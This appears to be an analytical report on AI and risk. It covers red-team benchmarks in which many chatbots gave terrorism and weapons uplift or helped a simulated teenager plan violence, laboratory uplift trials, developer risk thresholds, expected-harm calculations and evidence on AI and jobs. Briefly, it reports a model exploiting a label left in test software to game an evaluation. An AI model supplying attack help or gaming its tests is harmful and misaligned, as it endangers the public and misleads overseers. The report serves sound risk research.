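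A third of the responses gave usable uplift. ICCT incorrectly writes that a third of the models gave helpful responses, while DW reports 32% of more than 2,300 requests. Counting models gives a very different figure, as Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material that went beyond public information.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so searching only for apologetic phrases would have overstated the models' safety. They refused about 80% of prompts on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, firearms acquisition and improvised chemical weapons. The low refusal rate for edged weapons may matter less, since a knife attacker needs little instruction.

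The average compliance rate of one third combines versions of each prompt that stated a harmful purpose, an innocent purpose or none. When the purpose was openly harmful, the models complied only 17% of the time. Some of the other answers went to what looked like a legitimate researcher, and refusing all those requests would also block some legitimate research.

The sample of models also affects the average. It included two open-weight models that third parties had altered to remove their safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, and these two nearly always gave usable help when they complied, the rate for the other 25 would be about 28%. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, so the average represents the models on the market rather than the chatbots most people use. Claude was one of the two models that ranked safest.

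Hadley calls the results a lower bound because real users can ask again. They are a lower bound on how readily a given model will help, but not necessarily on the danger, because many usable answers will never reach anyone who wants to act on them and is able to.

A larger test in October 2026 covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. For example, a model that gives such an answer to one request in 200, at random, would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of failing a test of 200 requests. This strict standard makes sense if a single answer could be disastrous. But models that give one such answer and models that always help both count as failures, so the overall failure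 rate doesn't show how hard an attacker would have to try.

CCDH and CNN ran a simpler test in late 2025. Their testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried ten chatbots on violent scenarios (18 scenarios, according to AI Productivity's *Study*). The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in over half of their responses, with advice on such things as targets and weapons.

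Across the ten chatbots, 12% of responses discouraged violence. Claude did so in 76% of its responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged about 5%. Character.AI, a companion app, actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

In the CCDH test, most of the chatbots kept helping a child who appeared to be planning violence, when they could have tried to talk him out of it. The test has little to do with uplift, because a boy who asks where a politician's office is could find it on a map. But the chatbots' behavior is a serious failing even if every fact in their answers was on the first page of a search, and the large gap between Claude and the others suggests that companies can do something about it.

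### Does a chatbot add anything to a search engine?

Sceptics often object that chatbots only repeat what a determined person could find anyway. If so, even perfect safeguards would prevent very little. GAO's remark that the information wasn't new gives this objection some support.

Hadley's team tested whether chatbots only repeat search results. They used software to run web searches equivalent to each prompt, gathered what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded the difference between those results and the model's answer. Fifteen models gave answers that exceeded public information, and nine of those gave accurate, actionable detail. So many models do more than repeat search results. But the test rated only the text of the answers, so it doesn't show what people can do with them.

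People who take the threat seriously also respond to the objection by arguing that a chatbot's speed might help attackers even if every fact it gives is public.

Faster planning helps attackers less than GAO's contrast between hours and months implies. Suppose planning ordinarily takes six weeks, and obtaining materials and preparing take another thirteen. A chatbot that reduces the planning to a day cuts the total from nineteen weeks to about thirteen. The police then have less time to notice, which matters, and an impulsive person has less time to lose interest, but a patient attacker gains very little.

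A related advantage is that GAO's chatbots fitted a plan to particular places, while a search returns general pages. This tailoring is most useful to someone who is bad at planning.

Troubleshooting seems to me the most convincing reply, though the evidence is thin. A person can describe to an AI what went wrong and get suggestions for what to change, which a search engine can't offer. The Boko Haram interviewees described this kind of use, and it addresses the practical failures that defeat many amateurs. The value of troubleshooting depends on the advice being right, and it often isn't, as in the case of the eighteen motorcyclists who died.

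Hadley argues that for a person radicalising alone, small pieces of help add up over a long exchange, whereas sceptics imagine one decisive piece of information. The chatbot might clear up a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or just treat the project as serious. This could matter more than any technical help, but Hadley's benchmark can't test it because each conversation contained only one question. Long exchanges could also make violence less likely, because a chatbot that discourages it three times out of four may be the only voice in the person's life that does.

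A more moderate version of the objection survives. Some terrorism researchers argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and CSIS likewise expects AI to lower barriers but not to transform terrorism overnight. Broekaert and Clarke explain in work on the Islamic State for the Hudson Institute that extremists tend to adopt tools that are cheap, simple and easy to buy. Their examples include the man who scouted part of New Orleans with smart glasses before driving a truck into a crowd there on New Year's Day 2025. The glasses were new, but he could have scouted the street with a phone, and he killed people with the truck.

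Chatbots fit that description of an attractive tool very well, so terrorists will probably keep adopting them whether or not they make attacks deadlier. How much chatbots help probably depends on the user's training. A trained soldier gains little, while novices may gain a lot in relative terms but start with so little skill that most would still fail.

### What a convincing study would need

The missing evidence is a comparison between people who have AI and similar people who don't. Researchers can't run that experiment on terrorists, but they can run it on volunteers with a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as building a working radio from loose parts and installing it in an unfamiliar building by a deadline.

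Biology research offers an example of how to judge this evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, though many people had assumed that the novices failed for lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. Newer models did better on the same questions, so the trial's reassuring result was partly due to the weaknesses of 2025 models.

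A comparable study of attack planning would need several things:

- A comparison group that can use search engines, books and other people. Researchers should assign participants to the groups at random.
- Participants with different levels of skill, since an average over novices and engineers could hide a large effect on either.
- Physical tasks with a clear result. Graders who score only written plans will reward fluent text, and they shouldn't know which group a participant was in.
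- Models with their normal safeguards for some participants and without them for others, so that the study separates what a model knows from what it will tell a stranger.
- A record of mistakes that would have got a real attacker caught. A chatbot that makes someone more capable but also alerts its operator might reduce the number of attacks.

The study would also have to be large. If 5% of people succeed without AI and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, they need about 430 people in each group. The attack scenarios involve a doubling like this, and a trial with 153 people would usually miss it. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" is therefore not very reassuring.

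Real cases could supply the other half of the evidence if governments gave researchers access to their files. Suppose researchers had complete records of 200 plots, 60 of which involved chatbots. If 15 of those 60 (25%) reached the point of attack, compared with 21 of the other 140 (15%), plots with AI would have reached that point 1.7 times as often. Some of that gap might exist because more determined plotters use more tools, so researchers would have to compare plots with similar training, weapons and numbers of people. They would also need each suspect's chat logs and search history to see whether the chatbot supplied something the suspect had looked for and failed to find.

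Police already hold much of this material. Releasing it to vetted researchers would cost much less than running a new volunteer trial, and it would show how people who intended to carry out attacks used AI. But cases take years to reach court, so the files will mostly describe models that attackers no longer use. To keep up with new models, researchers would have to repeat the volunteer trials, ideally with the same tasks each time, so that they can detect a rise in the success rate before it appears in the case files.

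## Estimating the expected harm from attacks, including mass-casualty weapons

Without a measurement of how much AI helps attackers, an analyst can only put a range on the expected harm. Researchers count terrorist attacks and deaths carefully, and their counts give a baseline for the harm to expect if AI changes nothing. However, estimates of the factors by which AI might raise that baseline are mostly guesses.

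### How many people terrorists kill

The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025, 28% fewer than in 2024 and the lowest total since the series began in 2007. Just under 70% of the deaths occurred in five countries: Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Western countries had 57 deaths, including 28 in the United States, or about one for every 12 million Americans.

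Deaths from terrorism in the West rose by 280% in a year, but the totals are so small that one attack can double them. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia, as many as terrorists had killed in the whole of the West in 2024. A single bad year is therefore very little evidence that the threat has changed, whether because of AI or for any other reason.

The four scenarios are set in the United States, so the American figure is the starting point. Most terrorism deaths worldwide happen in or near wars, where armed groups hold territory and face weak police forces.

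### Why a quiet year is a poor guide

Attack sizes have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large attacks account for much of the total harm. A sample of fifty attacks therefore gives a poor estimate of the average death toll, because the next attack could kill more people than all fifty together. A sample that size works well for human height, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

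Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the death tolls fit a power law with an exponent of about 2.4. Under that curve, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer (10^1.4). For every 1,000 attacks that kill at least ten people, it implies:

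| Death toll | Number of attacks | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1,000 | 100% |
| At least 100 | 40 | 40% |
| At least 1,000 | 1.6 | 16% |
| At least 10,000 | 0.06 | 6% |

Half of these attacks kill 16 people or fewer, but the average is 35, because 4% of the attacks cause 40% of the deaths.

Terrorism deaths in the United States are also concentrated in a few attacks. Since 1968, two attacks there have killed more than 100 people: the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. Together they average about 54 deaths a year over the 58 years to 2025. Adding the 28 deaths in 2025, a year with no attack on that scale, gives roughly 80 a year. That is a better baseline than 28, though slightly high, because 2025 was the deadliest year for terrorism in the United States since 2019.

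Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% chance that at least one attack as large as September 11 would happen somewhere in the world in those forty years. They left September 11 out of the data and fitted several curves to thousands of resampled versions of the rest. Their estimate suggests that September 11 was unlikely, but not so unlikely that an analyst in 2000 would have been right to rule out an attack of that size.

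Clauset and Woodard's method assumes that the same process produces both small and very large attacks. A published *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Their *Rejoinder* (2014) replied that the worldwide distribution of attack sizes is surprisingly regular, which suggests that frequent small attacks carry information about rare large ones. I think this regularity is strong evidence for guns and bombs, since it has persisted through the spread of suicide attacks and the end of many terrorist groups. It is much weaker evidence if AI gives attackers a kind of weapon that hardly appears in the data. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem".

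Even without AI, the power-law curve is least reliable for the largest attacks, which matter most. Its exponent has a margin of error of 0.1 either way, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2.3, the full width of that margin, makes attacks that kill 10,000 people four times as common relative to attacks that kill ten. A log-normal curve fits the data about as well and predicts fewer extremely deadly attacks.

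### What AI might add

Officials compare deaths with the cost of a policy by using the value of a statistical life, a sum per death avoided that is derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's value for 2024 is $13.7 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay that amount to prevent one expected death. At that value, 80 deaths a year cost about $1.1 billion.

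Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which the total loss is the number of events multiplied by the size of each. For terrorism it helps to split the number of events in two:

deaths per year = attempts × chance of success × deaths per successful attack

AI could raise all three. A chatbot might encourage someone who would otherwise have given up, help a plotter avoid a mistake, or suggest a deadlier plan. The factors multiply, so modest changes add up quickly. The factors below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured any of them:

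| AI multiplies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success by | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Deaths per success by | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| All three together | 1.05 | 1.45 | 4.5 |
| Extra deaths a year | 4 | 36 | 280 |
| Cost of the extra deaths | $55 million | $500 million | $3.8 billion |

The high estimate is about 70 times the low one, although no single factor in the table is above 2. A real range could be wider. The factor for success could even be below 1, because police can use a chatbot's records to find a plotter.

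The factor for success probably also depends on who is plotting. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, security services foiled 97% of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of plots by adults only. If AI doubled the minors' success rate from 3% to 6%, they would still nearly always fail. Adults already succeed about a third of the time, so a much smaller relative gain for them would add more attacks per plot than that doubling. People acting alone carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, and they succeeded three times as often as groups. A chatbot can do some of the work of an accomplice without the risk that an accomplice might reveal the plot, which is a reason to worry most about help for lone adults.

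The same approach gives a rough probability for the small attack scenario, in which an attack kills at least 100 people within days and would not have happened without AI. Two attacks of that size in 58 years imply about a 16% chance of another, by any method, in any five years. The probability of the scenario over five years would be about 3% if AI raised the rate of such attacks by 20%, and about 16% if AI doubled it. But two attacks are a tiny sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 240 years to one every eight.

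### Biological and chemical weapons

No terrorist attack on record has killed 10,000 people. Clauset and Woodard's estimate implies a 0.3% to 1.1% chance per year of an attack on the scale of September 11 somewhere in the world, and under their curve an attack that kills 10,000 people is a little under a fifth as likely. If a tenth of such attacks happened in the United States, the American risk would be between about 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 5,000 a year. The deaths alone would cost $137 billion per attack, so the expected cost would be $7 million to $27 million a year.

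That number is very small for such a large disaster, and it's a weak guide to biological weapons. The attacks behind the curve killed people who were near a bomb, a gun or a fire, whereas an infection can spread to people the attacker never went near. Still, the calculation shows how much AI would have to raise the likelihood of such attacks to add a large expected cost. If AI made them ten times as likely, the extra expected cost would be at most about $250 million a year.

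#### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

People who doubt that mass-casualty attacks will become likely because of AI often point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. Aum was wealthy and had its own buildings, trained scientists and several years with little police interference. It released biological agents several times but is not known to have killed anyone with them. It had more success with a chemical weapon, but its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people at the time, far fewer than a well-planned bombing could have.

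Missing information was only part of Aum Shinrikyo's problem. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, describe how the group's own decisions also hindered it. The leaders chose people for their loyalty and kept the work secret, so few members were in a position to notice mistakes. They never managed to produce on the scale they wanted, and they rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid.

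A capable chatbot might have helped Aum by reviewing a plan without anyone else learning the secret, and by explaining why an attempt had failed. It couldn't have supplied buildings, materials or time, or made the leaders listen to bad news. But Aum is one group, and a luckier or more patient one might have killed many more people with the same resources.

#### A trial with 153 novices

The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues is the best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the models' safety classifiers turned off, so the trial tested the models' capabilities more than their refusals.

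Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their laboratory tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

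The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results are a little more favourable to AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Overall, AI probably helped somewhat, but the researchers saw no sign of a tenfold effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

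The trial's results may overstate what novices could do in practice, because it left out some obstacles that a terrorist would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the steps into one project.

The age of the models matters more, but it suggests that the results may understate the risk from current models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave wrong advice and are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case for frontier models.

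A gradual improvement in advice could also have a sudden effect. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If a novice has a 60% chance of completing each step, the project succeeds about 0.6% of the time. At 80% a step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and better advice won't help with a step like obtaining materials without attracting attention. But the example shows why a low completion rate in 2025 is weak evidence about the rate in 2027.

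#### The developers' thresholds

AI companies test new models for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and commit to stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, September 2026).

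OpenAI bases the High rating on four written tests, three of which GPT-6 Astra passed. On one, about fixing failed virology experiments, the model got 56% of the questions right, while 36 virologists averaged 22%. It passed another only because OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating what the model knows. OpenAI describes the rating as precautionary and says laboratory studies might change it. The Hong trial is a reason to take that caveat seriously, because models that did very well on written tests were not much help to novices in the laboratory.

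Setting the Critical threshold depends even more on judgement. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, but OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used a label left in the test's software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

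Anthropic also has two thresholds, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls CB-1 and CB-2. Both models meet CB-1, which concerns known weapons. A model would meet CB-2 if it could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could not. An outside group's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* notes how much that decision depended on exercises with human participants. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. According to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold this year, so this year's decisions are harder to compare with earlier ones.

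In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but cautions against placing too much confidence in the method. The test results he quotes are mixed. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2, under a 16-hour limit, would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no participant's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

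Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have triggered the threshold. Each new model does a bit better than the last, and the company then decides whether that's enough to cross it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and capabilities will jump suddenly, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." The ten-step example suggests he is right to worry, because a model can improve steadily on every test while its chance of completing the whole project rises sharply. A company that named that score in advance would at least find it harder to explain away a bad result.

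The thresholds are of limited use for estimating expected harm because they describe only what a model can do. A "High" rating is compatible with almost any probability of an attack, since it leaves out how many people want to attempt one and what else would stop them.

### Working backwards from the cost

If the annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 10,000, its expected cost is $14 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $1.4 billion a year. The trials and system cards don't rule out either probability. Break-even analysis calculates how much harm a measure must prevent to be worth its cost, so it doesn't require estimating the probability first.

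The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied break-even analysis to American counterterrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated that the United States had raised its yearly spending on homeland security by about $75 billion since 2001, and assumed that the extra spending stopped 45% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If each attack cost $100 million, the extra spending would be worthwhile only if there would be at least 1,667 attacks a year without it, or more than four a day. If each attack cost $200 billion, a rough figure for another September 11, one every 14 months would be enough.

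Mueller and Stewart found that some security spending is justified. In their work on aviation, cheap measures such as stronger cockpit doors passed a cost-benefit test, but air marshals, which cost much more, did not.

Suppose a safeguard against AI-assisted attacks costs $500 million a year. The table shows how often it must prevent an attack to justify that cost, first valuing each death at a round $13 million and then at the official value. The estimated harm from the smaller attack includes $200 million of other damage.

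| Attack | At $13 million per death | At $13.7 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | $1.5 billion; one every 3 years | $1.57 billion; one every 3.1 years |
| 10,000 deaths | $130 billion; one every 260 years | $137 billion; one every 274 years |

How often the measure must prevent an attack to justify its cost depends heavily on the size of the attack and barely changes when the value of a life is updated. It would be hard to justify the cost by preventing smaller attacks, because the United States has had only two attacks with more than 100 deaths in 58 years. For large attacks, the measure would need to prevent only one in 274 years, which seems much easier.

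Breaking even is harder than it sounds, because no safeguard stops every attack. If this one stops a tenth of them, it breaks even only if an attack that kills 10,000 people would otherwise happen every 27 years, or about a 17% chance in any five years. That rate is at least 180 times the one implied by the historical curve. Supporting the measure on these grounds requires believing that AI will increase the risk by a factor of hundreds, or that the safeguard will stop much more than a tenth of attacks.

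A safeguard could also break even if it were cheaper or if the attack were deadlier. One that costs $5 million a year and stops a tenth of large attacks would break even if such an attack were otherwise expected about once every 2,700 years. The $500 million measure would break even at the same rate if the attack were an engineered pandemic that killed a million Americans. So the case for expensive safeguards depends mainly on pandemics, and much less on the bombings and shootings in the case records. However, the value of a statistical life is unreliable at that scale because officials derive it from small risks to individuals. A million deaths would come to $13.7 trillion, but no survey has asked what a society would pay to avoid losing that many people.

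A common objection to Mueller and Stewart is that attacks may be rare because of counterterrorism spending. Their method allows for this, since it includes an estimate of how many attacks there would be without a given security measure. Nobody can observe that number. An official can use the method to calculate how high it would have to be to justify the measure, but she has to judge whether that figure is plausible.

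### Fear, overreaction and indirect costs

Counting only deaths and damaged property understates the cost of terrorism. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Five people died, a loss valued today at about $70 million, but cleaning the contaminated buildings cost around $320 million.

People also change their behaviour after an attack, in ways that can harm them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after September 11 because people drove instead of flying, which was still much safer. That is about half as many as the attacks killed. An analyst who leaves out the effects of fear will undercount the harm.

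Some economists go further and put a higher value on preventing deaths from terrorism because people dread them more than other deaths. Lisa Robinson and colleagues suggested in 2010 that analysts test a value twice the usual one. At that value, the attack with 100 deaths costs about $2.9 billion, and the $500 million measure must prevent one every six years instead of every three. Doubling is reasonable as a test, but an analyst who also adds the cost of fearful behaviour may be counting some of the same harm twice.

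Government responses to attacks cause the most indirect harm. The wars that followed September 11 cost the United States trillions of dollars, many times the damage from the attacks. A serious attack planned with a chatbot could lead to hurried restrictions on AI that do little against terrorists and a lot of harm to everyone else. It's not obvious whether the estimate should include this kind of harm. If legislators would predictably overreact, preventing the attack has the added benefit of preventing the overreaction. But if that benefit counts, the worse a government expects to behave, the more it can justify spending on prevention. It would probably do better to agree in advance on what it would and wouldn't restrict after an attack, which takes few resources.

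## Judging the evidence that AI is taking jobs

Analysts have far more data on jobs than on terrorist plots. The US government publishes employment figures every month, and payroll companies hold records on millions of workers. But these records rarely show why an employer cut a job, and never why an employer decided not to advertise one. So researchers have to infer AI's effect, usually by comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't.

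The national figures for late 2026 show no abrupt job loss. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell slightly, to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one.

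The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, but there are probably not very many of them at the moment. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. If all 1 million still wanted a job, counting them would raise the unemployment rate to about 4.6%. Many have probably retired or left the country, which would make the real figure lower.

Researchers disagree mostly about hiring, particularly whether AI is making it harder for young people to get their first office job.

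### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI affects hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and divides occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now have 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

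The researchers found no widespread displacement. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample. The shortfall among young workers is too small to change those totals much. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in exposed occupations at the start, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of jobs in the sample.

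The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into highly exposed occupations. Young workers generally became less likely to leave or lose a job, and the drop was at least as large in those occupations as in others. The gradual scenario counts only displaced workers, not people who never got hired, so even if AI caused the whole gap, almost none of it would count towards that scenario's million. An analyst who tracks only displacement will miss the drop in hiring, which is the effect with the most evidence behind it.

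Part of the case for blaming AI is that the declines depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude and found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. The declines were also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

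Exposed and unexposed occupations differ in many other ways, though, so the researchers also made comparisons that adjust for some of those differences. These estimates are for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth:

| Adjusted for | Employment growth relative to the least exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
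| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower |

The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so it is compatible with no effect.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it's hard to know whether the adjustment is right. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect. But the smaller estimate is closer to the truth if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range, which seems right. There are few good comparisons in the data because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every one of the least exposed occupations.

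The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed jobs for young people grew faster than unexposed ones until mid-2020 and then fell back relative to them, so some of the later decline might be a return to normal. But by November 2022 the two groups were back at about their 2018–2019 positions relative to each other, where a simple return to normal would have stopped, and exposed jobs have since fallen about 17 points below that. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists this further decline as a reason to suspect AI, but says that whether AI is the cause can't yet be answered definitively.

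### Why household surveys show a smaller effect

The gap is much smaller in government survey data than in ADP's payroll records. In ADP's records, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, it fell only 2 points behind over the same period, and the confidence interval includes zero.

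The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did 7 points worse than unexposed ones in ADP's records and 25 points better in the survey. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which explains some of the difference.

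ADP's sample also includes few small employers. If a graduate can't get an office job at a bank but gets one at a small clinic, the payroll data will show only the bank's missing job. The agreement about office jobs makes it hard to dismiss the payroll result as a quirk of ADP's customers. But multiplying 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would probably overstate the national loss by a lot.

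#### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. They chose June, July and August because many graduates enter the job market then, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

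Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either group. When they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't searching (the "sidelined unemployed"), the graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but its increase in 2026 still wasn't statistically significant.

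This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect, because AI may already have raised unemployment in some of the earlier summers used for comparison. A graduate who applies to law firms but ends up serving coffee also counts as employed. So the payroll result and this one can both be true if graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other work.

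#### Changes in the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has tracked the whole labour market since 2025. One of its measures is how fast the mix of occupations is changing. For example, if office work falls from 60% of jobs to 55% and everything else rises from 40% to 45%, the mix has shifted by 5 points. According to a Brookings review of research on AI and jobs, the mix has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

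EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab, in its October 14, 2026 update, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The lab also found no clear sign that AI's arrival had changed the mix of occupations. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) describes the lab reaching much the same conclusion a year earlier.

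A measure of the whole labour market is useful for ruling out a large, general upheaval, but it can easily miss anything smaller. For example, a hiring freeze for 22-year-olds would barely change the occupational mix in its first few years, because nearly all existing workers would still be in the same occupations.

### Longer searches without more dismissals

Two recent analyses of unemployment by occupation reach opposite conclusions. One of them, *What is really happening to jobs?*, is a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. It uses the Current Population Survey and finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. It concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, although AI may be partly responsible for the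 tough job market for new graduates.

Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. The difference in SIEPR's figures is only 0.08 points, so scoring or grouping occupations differently could easily reverse it.

Kaymak's explanation for the rise is more informative than its direction. Workers in exposed occupations aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but those who become unemployed are taking longer to find new ones. Economists measure these two things with the **separation rate**, the share of employed people who lose or leave work each month, and the **job-finding rate**, the share of unemployed people who find it. If people rarely enter or leave the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at about:

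separation rate ÷ (separation rate + job-finding rate)

With a monthly separation rate of 1% and a monthly job-finding rate of 24%, unemployment is 4%. If the job-finding rate drops to 19%, unemployment rises to 5% and the average search lengthens from about four months to more than five. A government that tracks only layoffs would miss this change because dismissals would not have increased.

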